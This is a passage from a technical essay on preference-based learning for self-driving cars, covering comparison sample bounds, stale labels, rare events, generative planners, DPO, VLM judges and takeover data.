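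The factor α weakens the main guarantee. With 20 steps, C equal to 2 and a permitted shortfall of a tenth of the highest score, H⁴C/ε² is 80,000 pairs, but this number must be divided by α, which shrinks exponentially when people respond sharply to differences in score. If one extra unit of score multiplies the odds of a preference by e, 1/α is about a billion. Lower sensitivity helps only up to a point, because people's answers then approach coin flips. Under Ren and Xie's definition, 1/α is always at least about 4.5H², or 1,800 for 20 steps, which raises the requirement to at least nearly 150 million pairs.

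Ren and Xie treat α as a constant of the preference model, though they acknowledge that it depends on trajectory length. They prove that their rate is the best possible when each drive comes with a numerical score, but they have no matching proof for comparisons. With a better algorithm or analysis, far fewer comparisons might therefore be enough. The figure of 150 million reflects how cautious the guarantee is rather than how much data a company would need.

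### What the labels leave open

Even unlimited preference labels would not determine the whole reward function. Ren and Xie show that the labels determine trajectory scores only up to a uniform shift, and only for trajectories that the behaviour policy produces. If one reward function scores every logged drive 3 points higher than another, both predict the same preferences. The labels also don't determine how a drive's score is divided among its steps when different divisions give the same totals.

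In the cruise-control example, every logged drive has the same distance total, so leaving out the distance weight lowers every score by the same amount and changes no preference. Once a policy starts closing gaps, the omitted amount differs between drives, and the learned ranking can be wrong. If the best policy ever uses a gap that the log lacks, C is infinite and the bound in Ren and Xie's theorem no longer applies.

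Comparisons also leave the reward partly undetermined when people compare only manoeuvres that start from the same traffic situation. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* points out that, for language models, adding an amount to the reward that depends only on the prompt leaves every preference unchanged. The equivalent for a car could be a bonus of 10 for every drive in the rain. The bonus doesn't change which manoeuvre is best, but it does affect any rule that requires the average reward to exceed a fixed level. Comparisons can therefore support a rule that passengers' comfort must improve on the present system by some margin, but a rule that comfort must reach 7 also requires someone to define what a score of zero means.

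Christiano and colleagues avoided some of this freedom, perhaps by accident. They could not reset their environments to a chosen state, so the two clips in a pair generally began in different states. This makes the answers harder to interpret, since a clip may look worse only because it began in a worse place. The researchers told labellers to judge only what happened in the clip.

### Improvement makes old comparisons stale

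As a policy improves, it stops behaving as it did in the trajectories people labelled. An early driving policy may weave between lanes and brake at random, so people's comparisons are about weaving and braking. A later policy stays in its lane, and the important differences are in how it merges. The reward function then has to score merges without labels on similar ones, and training favours any merges that the reward function overrates.

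Christiano and colleagues tested this by collecting all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout it. They used the same number of labels in the robotics tasks (700) and almost the same number in the games (5,000 instead of 5,500). The policy could still practise in the environment as much as before, and the labels came from a program that knew the true reward, so they contained no human error. The reward network nevertheless captured only part of the true reward, and the results were poor. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced extremely long, repetitive rallies.

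The experiment is unusually good at isolating the value of having fresh trajectories to label, but it used simple games and simulated robots, and its early comparisons came from policies that had barely begun to learn. A fleet log has roughly the opposite weakness, because it contains plenty of competent driving but few examples of the mistakes a new policy might make. Fresh trajectories are valuable for driving too, but the size of the benefit may differ.

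Their main system requested comparisons throughout training. In the robotics tasks, a quarter of the comparisons came from the untrained policy, and the rate of requests then fell gradually. In the games, the reward network trained on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that labels on new behaviour carried enough weight.

An online loop can also repair the missing distance weight. The car trains on weights of (1, 0) and starts to follow too closely. The next rollouts then include pairs that differ by (+2, −5), and a person who sees one is more likely than not to choose the slower, safer drive. The learner had given the faster drive an 88 per cent chance, so the label moves the weights in the direction −0.88 × (2, −5). With a step size of 0.1, they go from (1, 0) to about (0.82, 0.44). The faster drive now scores 0.55 less than the slower one, close to the true difference of 0.5. (The closeness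 is partly luck in the choice of step size, but the direction is not.)

This correction takes a few seconds of a labeller's time in a game, but on a road the car has to follow another vehicle too closely before anyone can object.

### Starting from demonstrations

Starting the car with a policy that already drives tolerably well can reduce that risk. Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025) analyse an algorithm that does this, BRIDGE, in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. BRIDGE first uses expert demonstrations to fit both a policy that imitates the expert and a model of how the environment responds. It then defines a set of policies close to the imitating one that, with high probability, includes the expert's own policy. In the online phase, people compare trajectories only from policies in that set.

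The width of the boundary shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations. The result that Macuglia and colleagues prove concerns *regret*, the total shortfall from the best policy over T rounds of comparison. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, it is at most

√T · √log(1 + T/n) + √T / √(n · γ_min)

where γ_min is the probability of the rarest situation that the expert ever reaches. For 1,000 rounds, going from 100 demonstrations to 10,000 cuts the first term by a factor of five and the second by a factor of ten. In driving, regret means time spent on the road with a worse policy, so demonstrations reduce the amount of poor driving needed to learn from comparisons. In simulated control tasks, BRIDGE also had lower regret than either imitation or online preference learning alone.

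The assumptions fit driving less well. The theorem requires a finite number of states and actions, known trajectory features, and demonstrations from an expert who follows the optimal policy. Rare events are a particular problem because of γ_min. If the expert meets a situation once in a million drives, the second term stays above √T until there are about a million demonstrations. Comparable methods without demonstrations already have regret that grows as √T, so until then the bound guarantees little benefit from demonstrations.

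A fleet log also records ordinary drivers rather than flawless experts. Macuglia and colleagues cite earlier theory in which offline data from non-experts gave no statistical advantage, although the learner in that work could observe the true reward. As n grows without limit, regret falls to zero because imitation alone reproduces the best policy, so the comparisons add nothing. Comparisons are most useful when the demonstrations are few or flawed, but the theorem covers only the first case.

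### Where a new trajectory costs only computation

Language models avoid most of these difficulties. Sun and van der Schaar (2024) argue in *InverseRLignment* that training a language model on a fixed dataset is an online problem, even though it looks offline because no annotator is available while the model trains. They classify a problem as online if the learner can interact with the environment's dynamics, whether or not it can consult someone about rewards. For text, the dynamics are known and deterministic, so the learner can always interact with them.

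Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, describe an idealised tool that theorists call a generative model, or simulator. The learner picks any state and action, and the simulator returns a sample of what happens next. They contrast this with settings where collecting data is expensive, slow or high-stakes, such as clinical trials and autonomous systems. Developers of self-driving cars can at best approximate the perfect simulator that language model developers have.

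The missing-feature problem is therefore much easier to fix for a chatbot. If every recorded pair of answers differs in length but not in accuracy, the developer can generate answers of equal length until some are accurate and others are not. Old comparisons still become less useful as the model changes, but the developer can generate new answers for people to compare within minutes. The developer can run short of labels, however. Sun and van der Schaar note that continuously questioning annotators is ideal in both theory and experiment but can be prohibitively expensive.

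A language model loses this advantage when it works as an agent and its actions affect things outside the text. It may send an email, change a database or order a laboratory test. The next part of its state is then a reply, an error message or a measurement, which joining pieces of text cannot produce. If each trajectory includes a test that takes a day, 5,500 pairs of trajectories would take one laboratory instrument about 30 years.

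Irreversible actions cause a further problem, because a fair comparison needs two trajectories from the same starting point. Once an agent has deleted the only copy of a customer's records, it can't go back and produce a trajectory in which it asks for permission first. The developer can let the agent practise on a copy of the database, but this simulation doesn't include customers' reactions to a real deletion.

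## The case that driving lacks the right trajectories

Companies hold enormous amounts of recorded driving, so the case for scarcity depends on which trajectories are missing from it. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used 447,000 hours, or 5.6 million miles, all driven by safety drivers at the robotaxi company Waymo. But a car meets each traffic situation only once, so the log contains only what the driver did. If the driver waits behind a truck, the log contains no overtake from the same starting point with the same car coming up in the next lane, and nobody can go back to record one.

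### One recorded path per scene

Baniodeh and colleagues drew 541 million training examples from their log, each with 5 seconds of history and the 11 seconds of movement that followed. The history covers the shape of the road, the traffic lights, and the position, heading, speed and size of nearby road users. There is less variety than in 541 million separate examples, because each 30-second stretch of driving yields about nine that overlap. The log also includes the other road users' movements, but each road user, like the Waymo car, took only one path.

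Comparing two ways of driving therefore means either using two different scenes, which mixes differences in the driving with differences in the situation, or comparing the recorded path with one that nobody drove.

Imitation learning doesn't need alternative trajectories, but it treats every departure from the recorded one as an error. The usual measure is average displacement error, which is the average distance between the planned and recorded paths over time. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) object in *WOD-E2E* that several different paths can be reasonable in the same scene. If the recorded driver stayed 30 metres behind the truck, a safe overtake at 5 metres per second faster than the truck would be off by about 12.5 metres on average over five seconds. A plan that steadily closes the gap to 15 metres over the same time would be off by only 7.5 metres, so tailgating would score better than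 overtaking safely.

### The scenes that people have rated

Xu and colleagues, who also work at Waymo, built a dataset that supplies some of the missing alternatives. It has 4,021 segments of 20 seconds, chosen because something unusual happens in them. (The paper gives the total as about 12 hours, but 4,021 such segments would total about 22.) For each rated segment, a labeller finds the moment when the car must make an important decision. A motion model generates up to 64 paths for the next five seconds, software reduces them to a varied set, usually of fewer than 12, and the labeller picks three and scores each from 0 to 10. At least one of the three must be good driving.

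| Collection | Size | What people judged |
|---|---|---|
| Log used by Baniodeh and colleagues | 447,000 hours | Nothing; it holds one recorded path per road user |
| Dataset of Xu and colleagues, all segments | 4,021 segments | Whether the scene is unusual |
| The same dataset, segments with public ratings | 479 segments | Three possible paths per segment |

The public ratings therefore cover 1,437 paths, which total two hours of movement and give 1,437 pairs to compare. Christiano and colleagues used 5,500 comparisons for a single Atari game. Waymo also has ratings for the 1,505 test segments, which it used to score competition entries, but it released the 2,037 training segments without ratings.

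These small numbers reflect a shortage of labels, which makes them weaker evidence of scarce trajectories than they seem. The motion model can propose as many paths as anyone wants, so the rated set is small either because trained labellers are slow or because Waymo chose to release only part of it.

The proposed paths have a shortcoming that more labellers would not fix. Nobody drove them, and labellers see them drawn over a recording in which all the other traffic moves as it did when it was recorded. If a path pulls out in front of a car in the overtaking lane, that car doesn't brake in response, so the labeller has to guess what its driver would have done.

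The scoring also reflects a judgement about how much each fault matters. A path starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 each for needless braking and inefficient progress. By these deductions alone, a path whose only fault is a collision scores 8, the same as one that brakes needlessly and makes inefficient progress. Labellers can deduct more when a path has several faults, as a path with a collision probably would.

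### How rare the useful scenes are

In a case study, Xu and colleagues searched 6,391,012 miles of driving logs for events such as a cyclist losing control, debris in the lane or an emergency vehicle blocking the road. Automatic rules and a model that reads images narrowed the logs to 6,888 miles. People then rejected about 70 per cent of those, leaving roughly 2,000 miles, or 0.03 per cent of the total.

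Most unusual driving scenes are not dangerous. *nuReasoning* (2026) contains 20,000 clips that experts confirmed as rare events, each scored for difficulty. About 81 per cent fall in the lowest difficulty band of the released set, where the car has to slow down or leave more room but nobody comes close to a collision. Only 0.4 per cent, or 80 clips, are in the top band. The main open datasets for this kind of research, such as nuScenes, contain mostly ordinary driving. According to Xu and colleagues, a planner can do well on nuScenes by extrapolating the car's past motion without using the camera images.

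Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that rare events are hard to learn from even after a company has recorded them. A neural network learns by adjusting its parameters along a gradient, which it estimates by averaging over n training examples. Let Y be one example's contribution to one component of that gradient, μ its true average, and p the share of examples that are safety-critical. Liu and Feng assume that the contributions of ordinary driving average out to zero. The network can then average over everything, or count ordinary examples as zero, and expect the same gradient either way. The noise differs:

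Variance using all examples = (E[Y²] − μ²) / n

Variance using only critical examples = (E[Y² · 1_critical] − μ²) / n

Here 1_critical is 1 for a critical example and 0 otherwise. Liu and Feng also assume that the size of Y doesn't depend on whether an example is critical, so E[Y² · 1_critical] = p · E[Y²]. The second variance is then at most p times the first. If one example in a million is critical, leaving the ordinary driving in makes the variance at least a million times larger, so the network needs at least a million times as many examples for the same precision. The variance grows in proportion to 1/p. Liu and Feng call this growth exponential because they define rarity as the number of zeros in 1/p.

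How much the result matters depends on the second assumption, that a minute of ordinary driving behind a truck disturbs the gradient as much as a near-collision does. Liu and Feng defend this mainly for the start of training, when the network's parameters are random. Once the network predicts ordinary driving well, those examples should disturb the gradient much less, and the penalty should fall far below a million.

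For a linear reward learned from comparisons, ordinary pairs may add no noise, because pairs with equal distance totals leave the distance weight unchanged. The remaining difficulty is finding informative pairs. The cruise-control example needed only 50 labels on informative pairs. If one pair in a million is informative and people label pairs at random, they need about 50 million comparisons to see 50 informative ones. At four seconds per comparison, that is roughly 55,000 hours of work.

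A program that picks out short gaps reduces this to 50 labels and a few minutes. Liu and Feng also recommend training on the rare events alone, but warn that they are difficult to recognise. In perception, ordinary examples often outnumber critical ones by more than a million to one, while methods for unbalanced data usually handle ratios below a thousand to one. Filtering also cannot add events that are missing from the log, and a safer car produces fewer of these events.

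The preprint of *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) estimates that a car as safe as a human driver covers about 100 million miles per fatality. At that rate, only one in 18 logs the size of the one Baniodeh and colleagues used would contain a fatal crash. The preprint adds that the learner needs near-misses as well as crashes, because it has to find out what separates the two outcomes.

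### Bad driving that nobody may collect

Preference learning needs a new policy's mistakes for comparison, and the near-misses in driving logs are a poor substitute because they come from drivers who were trying to avoid them. A pair of trajectories that involves no real trade-off, for instance between comfort and safety, may improve the policy very little, as Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey of how researchers refine driving models after imitation learning.

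Logs of good driving also contain few examples of recovery. Yang and colleagues describe a car that drifts slightly from the centre of its lane. A human driver corrects the drift at once, so the log rarely shows a car returning safely from well out of position. A policy trained on that log may make a small error, reach a position that is rare in the log, make a larger error there and eventually leave the road.

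Christiano and colleagues let an untrained policy act at random in games. Doing the same on a public road would endanger people who never agreed to take part. A closed track removes most of the danger, and professional drivers can stage short gaps and hard braking there, but it has none of the ordinary drivers whose reactions the car needs to learn about.

Accident records provide less trajectory data than their number suggests. In *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) analyzed 2,100 accidents involving cars with automated driving or driver assistance and 35,113 involving human-driven cars, but still described data on the automated cars as scarce. Reports that give only the type of collision and the damage also leave out the sequence of actions that a trajectory would record.

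Logs do contain bad driving by other people, because a car's sensors record whoever cuts in front of it. This weakens the claim that fleets record only good driving, although *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) points out that aggressive cut-ins remain extremely infrequent. Baniodeh and colleagues tested how much a planner can learn from watching other drivers by training models without the Waymo car's own paths and then measuring how well they predicted that car. Ten miles of observed driving helped as much as two to three miles of demonstrations. All the observations came from Waymo's own vehicles, so observations from other sources may help less. A new policy may also fail in ways that human drivers don't, for example by braking hard for a plastic bag.

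### One driver's share

Pooling data from many drivers gives a larger log, but the preferences learned from it may match none of them, as in Koev's mixture of egoists and altruists. A car meant to suit one driver has much less data to learn from. If she drives 12,000 miles a year and 0.03 per cent of them are unusual in Waymo's sense, she drives about 3.6 unusual miles a year, spread over construction sites, cyclists, debris and several other kinds of event. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* reports an average of about 500,000 miles between crashes for conventional cars, which would take her about 42 years to drive.

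Her everyday preferences are much easier to learn. Thousands of miles of driving show how fast she likes to go, how closely she follows and when she changes lanes. The small sample is mainly a problem for rare choices, such as whether to brake hard for an animal with another car close behind. Even for these, a learner may need fewer examples than the count suggests. Liu and Feng observe that people typically learn to drive with less than a hundred hours of training, and suggest that models with broad general knowledge could also learn from little driving data. If so, the shortage is partly due to today's learning methods.

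### What more logged driving achieves

Adding ordinary driving data improves planners, which is the main evidence against the case for scarcity. Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 models of different sizes to predict the movements of eight road users. As they increased computing power, model size and data together, the prediction error fell along a power law, with each tenfold increase in computing power cutting the error by roughly the same proportion. A power law with a floor, below which the error does not fall, fitted better. The floor may reflect human driving that nobody can predict, or the limited data and the simple description of each scene.

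Baniodeh and colleagues estimate that the best use of ten times the computing is to train a model about 4.3 times as large on 2.8 times as many examples. With the same computing budget, the best driving model is about 50 times smaller than the best language model and trains on much more data relative to its size. They suspect that models need this data to capture less common kinds of driving. Their study is therefore evidence both that more logs help and that ordinary driving is an inefficient source of unusual events.

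The improvement carried over to closed-loop simulation, where the car's own actions affect what happens next. Each test lasted 30 seconds and included recorded and simulated road users. The car failed a test if it caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. The number of failures fell steadily as the models grew.

Earlier work supports this. Baniodeh and colleagues summarise a study by Zheng and colleagues (2024) in which performance followed a power law over 30,000 hours of driving, and a larger share of unusual scenes brought significant gains. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) cites another study with roughly log-linear gains, meaning that each doubling of the data improves performance by a similar amount, so each further gain takes more data than the last. *SimScale* (2025) also reports that other researchers saw diminishing gains as they went from thousands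 of logs to millions.

In some newer experiments, gains level off much sooner. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), a planner trained by imitation collided less, left the road less often and made more progress toward the goal as its training data grew, but it approached a plateau after about 20,000 scenes. In *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026), gains slowed after about 8,000 scenes for a planner that outputs a single best path. A diffusion planner, which generates paths by gradually removing noise and can represent several good options, kept improving at the same rate up to the largest dataset tested. A plateau can therefore come from the planner instead of the data, so one reached at 20,000 scenes is weak evidence of how much a different model would gain from millions more.

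A fixed driving log may also support more training than its length suggests. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) reports more than 200 training runs on one collection of driving video, in which repeated footage worked about as well as new footage. The amount of footage was not yet limiting performance, but the task was to generate realistic video, which is different from choosing how to drive.

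Most of these results measure how well a model reproduces recorded driving. A car that waits where Waymo's driver overtook can count as a failure in the closed-loop test, even if every passenger would have preferred to wait. The scaling results for collisions do bear on what people value, since hardly anyone wants a collision. Waymo's safety drivers may also drive more the way passengers want than the general public does, in which case imitating them would come closer to what passengers prefer. Imitation would still fall short in a case Yang and colleagues mention, where two plans are equally far from the recorded path but one is smooth and the other brakes and accelerates hard.

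Xu and colleagues had both recorded paths and ratings, so they could compare displacement error directly with a score based on the ratings. They found only a mild relationship across 19 competition entries. WayNet had one of the smallest displacement errors but a much lower rating score than most, while HMVLM had the opposite pattern. The rating score is approximate. At speeds above about 40 kilometres an hour, a plan receives a rated path's full score if it ends within 7.2 metres lengthwise and 1.8 metres sideways of that path after five seconds. The six entries with published descriptions all scored between 7.5 and 8.0, and a range that narrow can hide a stronger relationship. The comparison is still the most direct evidence here that predicting drivers better doesn't reliably produce driving that people rate more highly.

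### Insulin and humanoid robots

*Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) extends the argument about rarity to medical devices and robots. Insulin dosing is much like driving. A pump and a glucose sensor can record every dose and what followed, but not what a different dose would have done at the same moment. A dosing policy most needs to avoid dangerously low blood sugar, and no doctor would induce it repeatedly to collect comparisons. Patients also respond differently to the same dose, so using other people's data is less reliable for dosing than for driving.

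Humanoid robots lack even ordinary trajectories. Millions of people drive cars every day, but people don't operate humanoids in daily life, so a company has to produce demonstrations specially. Baniodeh and colleagues similarly contrast driving logs, which cars can collect passively, with the slow, costly demonstrations needed to teach robots to handle objects. Examples of bad behaviour are easier to obtain, at least early on, because a humanoid that falls over in an empty laboratory damages only itself. Once humanoids do work such as lifting patients out of bed, a fall could injure the patient.

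## The view that recorded driving can yield more preferences

A recorded scene contains only one path for the car, but a company can add others later with a *generative planner*, a model that learns from recorded driving and can produce many different trajectories for the same scene. For the moment when the driver waited behind the truck, it can propose an overtake, and a person or a program can then judge which is better. On this view, the log already contains real traffic, which is the expensive part of the data, and adding the alternatives and judgements takes only computing and labelling time.

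The log has no overtake of this truck, but it may have thousands of overtakes of other trucks, and the planner can use what it learned from them to propose one here. Its proposals therefore depend on driving from across the log. Ren and Xie's guarantee for offline comparisons likewise allows good actions to be scattered across the log. The proposals also start from exactly the same situation, so comparing them is fair.

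### Selecting drives in a wanted style

*Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to make a planner drive more assertively. Its method, TrajHF, starts from a diffusion planner trained on up to 6 million samples from 487,812 clips collected by the Chinese carmaker Li Auto. The style labels cover only 4,489 clips with 78,041 frames, all chosen as examples of "aggressive" driving.

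Most driving shows no particular style, so the team looked for scenes where style is visible, such as passing a vehicle by using the oncoming lane. Searching by hand was inefficient, so they sorted *takeovers*, moments when a human driver takes control from the automated system, into six classes such as "too aggressive" and "too conservative". These classes helped them write rules or train models to find similar scenes. Software then picked the frames where the car began to change speed or direction, and people checked a random sample.

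For each labelled frame, the planner draws eight trajectories, each four seconds long. A trajectory's reward falls with its distance from the recorded aggressive one, with equal weight on the average distance and the distance at the end. The learner then compares each reward r with those of the whole group:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Three candidates with rewards of −1, −2 and −3 would get values of about +1.2, 0 and −1.2. Training makes candidates with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely. A second term keeps the planner close to its original behaviour so that it doesn't lose its general driving ability.

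People's only role in TrajHF is to choose the recorded drives, and they do not compare the eight candidates with each other. This makes the method closer to imitating selected demonstrations than to the RLHF of Christiano and colleagues. A candidate that passes a cyclist more safely than the recorded driver did gets a lower reward for that difference.

Li and colleagues asked people to judge the results because distance from the recorded path doesn't show whether a car overtakes. Five professional annotators compared the fine-tuned planner with the original on 199 test clips. They found it equal or better in 75 per cent of cases, against 65 per cent for a planner fine-tuned on the same data by ordinary supervised learning. This measure is generous because ties count as successes, so a planner identical to the original would score 100 per cent. The annotators preferred the original in a quarter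 of cases, but the 75 per cent figure combines ties with cases where they preferred the new planner. The team also chose clips where the original planner clearly departed from the desired style.

Fine-tuning also made the proposals less varied. On the aggressive test clips, a measure of diversity fell from 0.36 to 0.26. The average proposal moved closer to the recorded path, but the closest one moved further away. The lower diversity is a disadvantage for anyone collecting more comparisons from the same planner. Li and colleagues acknowledge that style labels are subjective, inconsistent and costly, and that the labels' quality and diversity affect how well the planner generalises.

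### Direct preference optimisation

When a judge does compare the candidates, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO) can train the planner on the answers without first fitting a reward function. The method comes from work on language models. Its starting point is a common form of RLHF, in which the policy seeks a high score but pays a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, here the planner before fine-tuning. For a scene s, the best policy under this trade-off is

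π(τ | s) = π_ref(τ | s) · exp(G(τ)/β) / Z(s)

where β sets the size of the penalty and Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

G(τ) = β log [π(τ | s) / π_ref(τ | s)] + β log Z(s)

A policy therefore implies a score for every trajectory: the more it has raised a trajectory's probability, the higher the score. The term with Z(s) is the same for all trajectories in a scene, so it cancels when we subtract one score from another. The Bradley-Terry model needs only that difference. If the judge prefers τ⁺ to τ⁻, the loss is

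L = −log σ(β log [π(τ⁺)/π_ref(τ⁺)] − β log [π(τ⁻)/π_ref(τ⁻)])

Suppose the original planner gives a probability of 60 per cent to waiting behind the truck, 20 per cent to overtaking and the rest to other manoeuvres. The judge prefers overtaking. Before training, both ratios are 1, so the model gives this preference a probability of 50 per cent and the loss is 0.69. If training raises overtaking to 30 per cent and lowers waiting to 50 per cent, then with β = 1 the difference in score is log 1.5 − log 0.83, or about 0.59. The predicted probability of the preference rises to 64 per cent and the loss falls to 0.44.

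This suits a fixed log because training needs only the pairs and the two planners, with no new rollouts. But the loss depends only on the difference between the two ratios, so it can fall even when both trajectories become less likely, as long as the rejected one's likelihood drops more. The planner then shifts probability towards trajectories that nobody has judged.

### A vision-language model as the judge

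A *vision-language model* (VLM) takes images and text and answers in text. In *VL-DPO*, Xu, Jerfel and colleagues (2026) used one to judge driving. Most of them work at Waymo, and they tested their method on the rated dataset that Xu, Lin and colleagues built there.

Their planner proposes 12 trajectories for each scene. The VLM, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, gets a wide front view from the car's cameras, four earlier frames one second apart, the car's speed and its route. It also gets 12 views from above, each with one candidate drawn in. Its instructions are to describe the scene, identify important objects and how they relate to each other, predict their movements, assess the risks and recommend an action before choosing a trajectory. Pairing its choice with each of the other 11 gives 11 comparisons, whereas the three human-rated paths in a scene give only three.

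The ratio of 11 pairs to three exaggerates the difference in information. All 11 pairs come from the VLM's choice of one trajectory out of 12, and it doesn't rank the 11 it rejects. That choice has 12 possible outcomes, while a human ranking of three paths has six.

Xu, Jerfel and colleagues fine-tuned the planner on 2,037 scenes and tested it on another 479. The rater feedback score is the ratings-based measure that Xu, Lin and colleagues used. Displacement error here is the distance from the path people rated highest.

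| Training after the original planner | Rater feedback score | Displacement error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.29 | 3.11 m |
| VLM preferences only | 7.44 | 3.79 m |
| Imitation of the path people rated highest | 7.84 | 3.08 m |
| Imitation, then human preferences | 8.01 | 2.67 m |
| Imitation, then VLM preferences | 8.16 | 2.88 m |

The last row is 11.94 per cent above the original planner's score and 4.07 per cent above imitation alone. (The paper also reports a 10 per cent fall in displacement error, but this uses a figure of 3.20 metres for the original planner from another table. With the figure above, the fall is 7.6 per cent.)

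Imitating human-rated paths accounts for nearly two thirds of the rise in the rating score, so the best result still depends on human judgements of every training scene. VLM preferences alone achieve about a sixth of the rise and increase the displacement error by 22 per cent. With them, the planner moved further from the path people liked best but scored slightly better, which is possible because the score allows a tolerance around three different paths. The freedom DPO leaves for unjudged trajectories may also have contributed.

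Training on VLM preferences gave the planner a higher rating score than training on human ones, but also a larger displacement error. Xu, Jerfel and colleagues suggest that 11 systematic comparisons teach the planner more about what to avoid than three noisy human ones. But the VLM chose among the planner's own 12 proposals, while people had rated three other paths, so the experiment can't separate this explanation from others. Asking people to choose among the same 12 proposals would be a fairer test of the VLM as a judge.

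A more direct check gave less impressive results. Before any fine-tuning, the trajectories the VLM chose scored 7.30 on average, against 7.23 for those the planner ranked most likely, and had 8 per cent lower displacement error. The VLM's choices were therefore somewhat better than the planner's, but this is little evidence of how often they match a person's.

The VLM can also name a manoeuvre, such as a left lane change, instead of ranking options. When the planner took that name as an input, the rating score reached 8.06 and the displacement error fell to 2.72 metres. However, the VLM must then run while the car is driving, whereas the preference method uses it only to prepare the training data.

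### What a takeover reveals

People who supervise automated cars already judge the driving whenever they take over. These judgements require no extra labelling time, and the recordings contain the automated system's mistakes on real roads, which logs of careful human drivers lack.

A takeover is ambiguous evidence that the driver preferred what she did to what the car was about to do. She may have taken over late, after the car had already come too close to the truck. Her hard braking is then a good response to a position that a good driver would have avoided, and a planner that imitates it learns to brake late. She may also have taken over unnecessarily, half a second before the car would have braked by itself. Nobody can tell these cases apart with certainty from the log, because the takeover prevents the car from completing its plan. Some takeovers aren't about driving style. In the fleet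 logs studied in *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), 36 per cent of takeovers mainly involved navigation, for example when the car missed a right turn.

The absence of a takeover is ambiguous too, because a passenger who dislikes a short gap may put up with it or may not notice it in time.

Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, derive several preferences from one intervention. In their driving simulator, a supervisor sees where the car's current action would take it over the next second. If the predicted path leads to a crash, she takes control. The learner records that she prefers her action to the car's in the present state, and assumes that she would also prefer it in the next few states the car would have reached. The car thus learns to avoid dangerous positions it never entered.

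The assumption becomes less reliable the further ahead the learner predicts. Steering left may be correct now but wrong half a second later. Extending the preference over more predicted states covers more of the dangerous ones, but also makes more of the labels wrong. Cai and colleagues prove a bound on the learned policy's shortfall that reflects this trade-off, and in their driving experiments four predicted states, or 0.4 seconds, worked best.

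With a human supervisor, the method reached a 76 per cent success rate after 10,000 simulated steps. The supervisor controlled 2,900 of those steps, or a little under five minutes of driving. The best competing method reached 46 per cent with 4,900 human-controlled steps. In a separate test with a program as supervisor, removing the preference loss cut success from 81 to 42 per cent, and removing imitation cut it to 4 per cent. As in the VLM experiment, preferences worked best as an addition to imitation. However, the car practised online in a simulator, and the method assumes that the supervisor always knows the best correction.

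### Marking driving before a takeover as negative

Ren and colleagues collected 11,162 segments of driving around real takeovers on production vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai, each covering 30 seconds before and 30 seconds after a takeover. They treated a recorded six-second trajectory as a negative example if a takeover occurred within it.

This label doesn't show which alternative would have been better, so the team first builds a set of candidates. The deployed planner supplies 32 trajectories, and the team randomly stretches and shrinks each one to produce three variants. It creates five more candidates by moving the driver's correction 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier. If the driver braked three seconds into the recording, the car brakes after two seconds in one candidate and after one second in another. The set also includes the recorded trajectory.

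A separate network learns to score these candidates. For each negative example, it minimises

log(1 + exp(s_recorded − s_alternatives))

where s_recorded is the score of the recorded trajectory and s_alternatives is a kind of average over the others. This pushes the recorded trajectory down relative to the group without declaring any particular alternative good. Elsewhere, the network learns mainly to favour candidates close to the recorded driving. It then chooses new training targets for the planner, but only in the six seconds before a takeover and only when a candidate scores clearly higher than the recording. About a third of those targets change.

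Ren and colleagues tested the retrained planners in closed loop, in 587 scenes reconstructed from takeover logs that they had kept out of training:

| Training after deployment | Scenes passed |
|---|---|
| None | 70.9% |
| Imitate the best-scoring of the planner's own 32 trajectories | 73.4% |
| Imitate the recorded takeovers directly | 75.3% |
| Use the wider set of candidates and negative labels | 81.6% |

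The results support the paper's reading of takeovers. On a slightly different set of 591 scenes, the full method passed 81.4 per cent. A version that used paired labels, with the recorded takeover trajectory as the preferred one, passed 76.3 per cent, slightly worse than the 77.2 per cent for a version with no preference labels. Simply pairing the human correction with the machine's plan can therefore waste the information in a takeover.

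The test measures only part of what people want. A car passes if it produces valid trajectories and avoids moving objects, fixed obstacles and kerbs, even if the drive is rough.

### Labels for single trajectories

Negative labels of this kind are *unpaired*, meaning that each applies to one trajectory and doesn't need a matching better one. Unpaired labels also help when a planner produces many candidate trajectories but few useful pairs. *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea in a planner called EMPlan, using Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, which makes desirable outputs more likely and undesirable ones less likely without pairing them.

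A program supplies these labels instead of people. It combines measures such as collisions, staying on the road, comfort and progress into one reward, and labels a trajectory desirable if the reward is above −0.6 and undesirable if it is below −1.0. The reward is a sum of logarithms, so a near-zero safety score outweighs good progress. This makes labels easy to produce, but the planner learns the preferences that the designers wrote into the program.

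Chen and colleagues also label only the quarter of candidates closest to what the human driver did. This concentrates training on fine distinctions between similar trajectories. But if the driver waited when overtaking was safe, it may exclude the overtake, the most useful alternative, because that path is far from the recorded one.

### Personal driving from short records

One driver meets few unusual situations in a year, so Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Drive My Way*, had 30 people drive the same 20 scenarios in the CARLA simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. The scenarios included merging, overtaking and vehicles cutting in. Each person also filled in a questionnaire about their background, driving history and usual reasons for driving.

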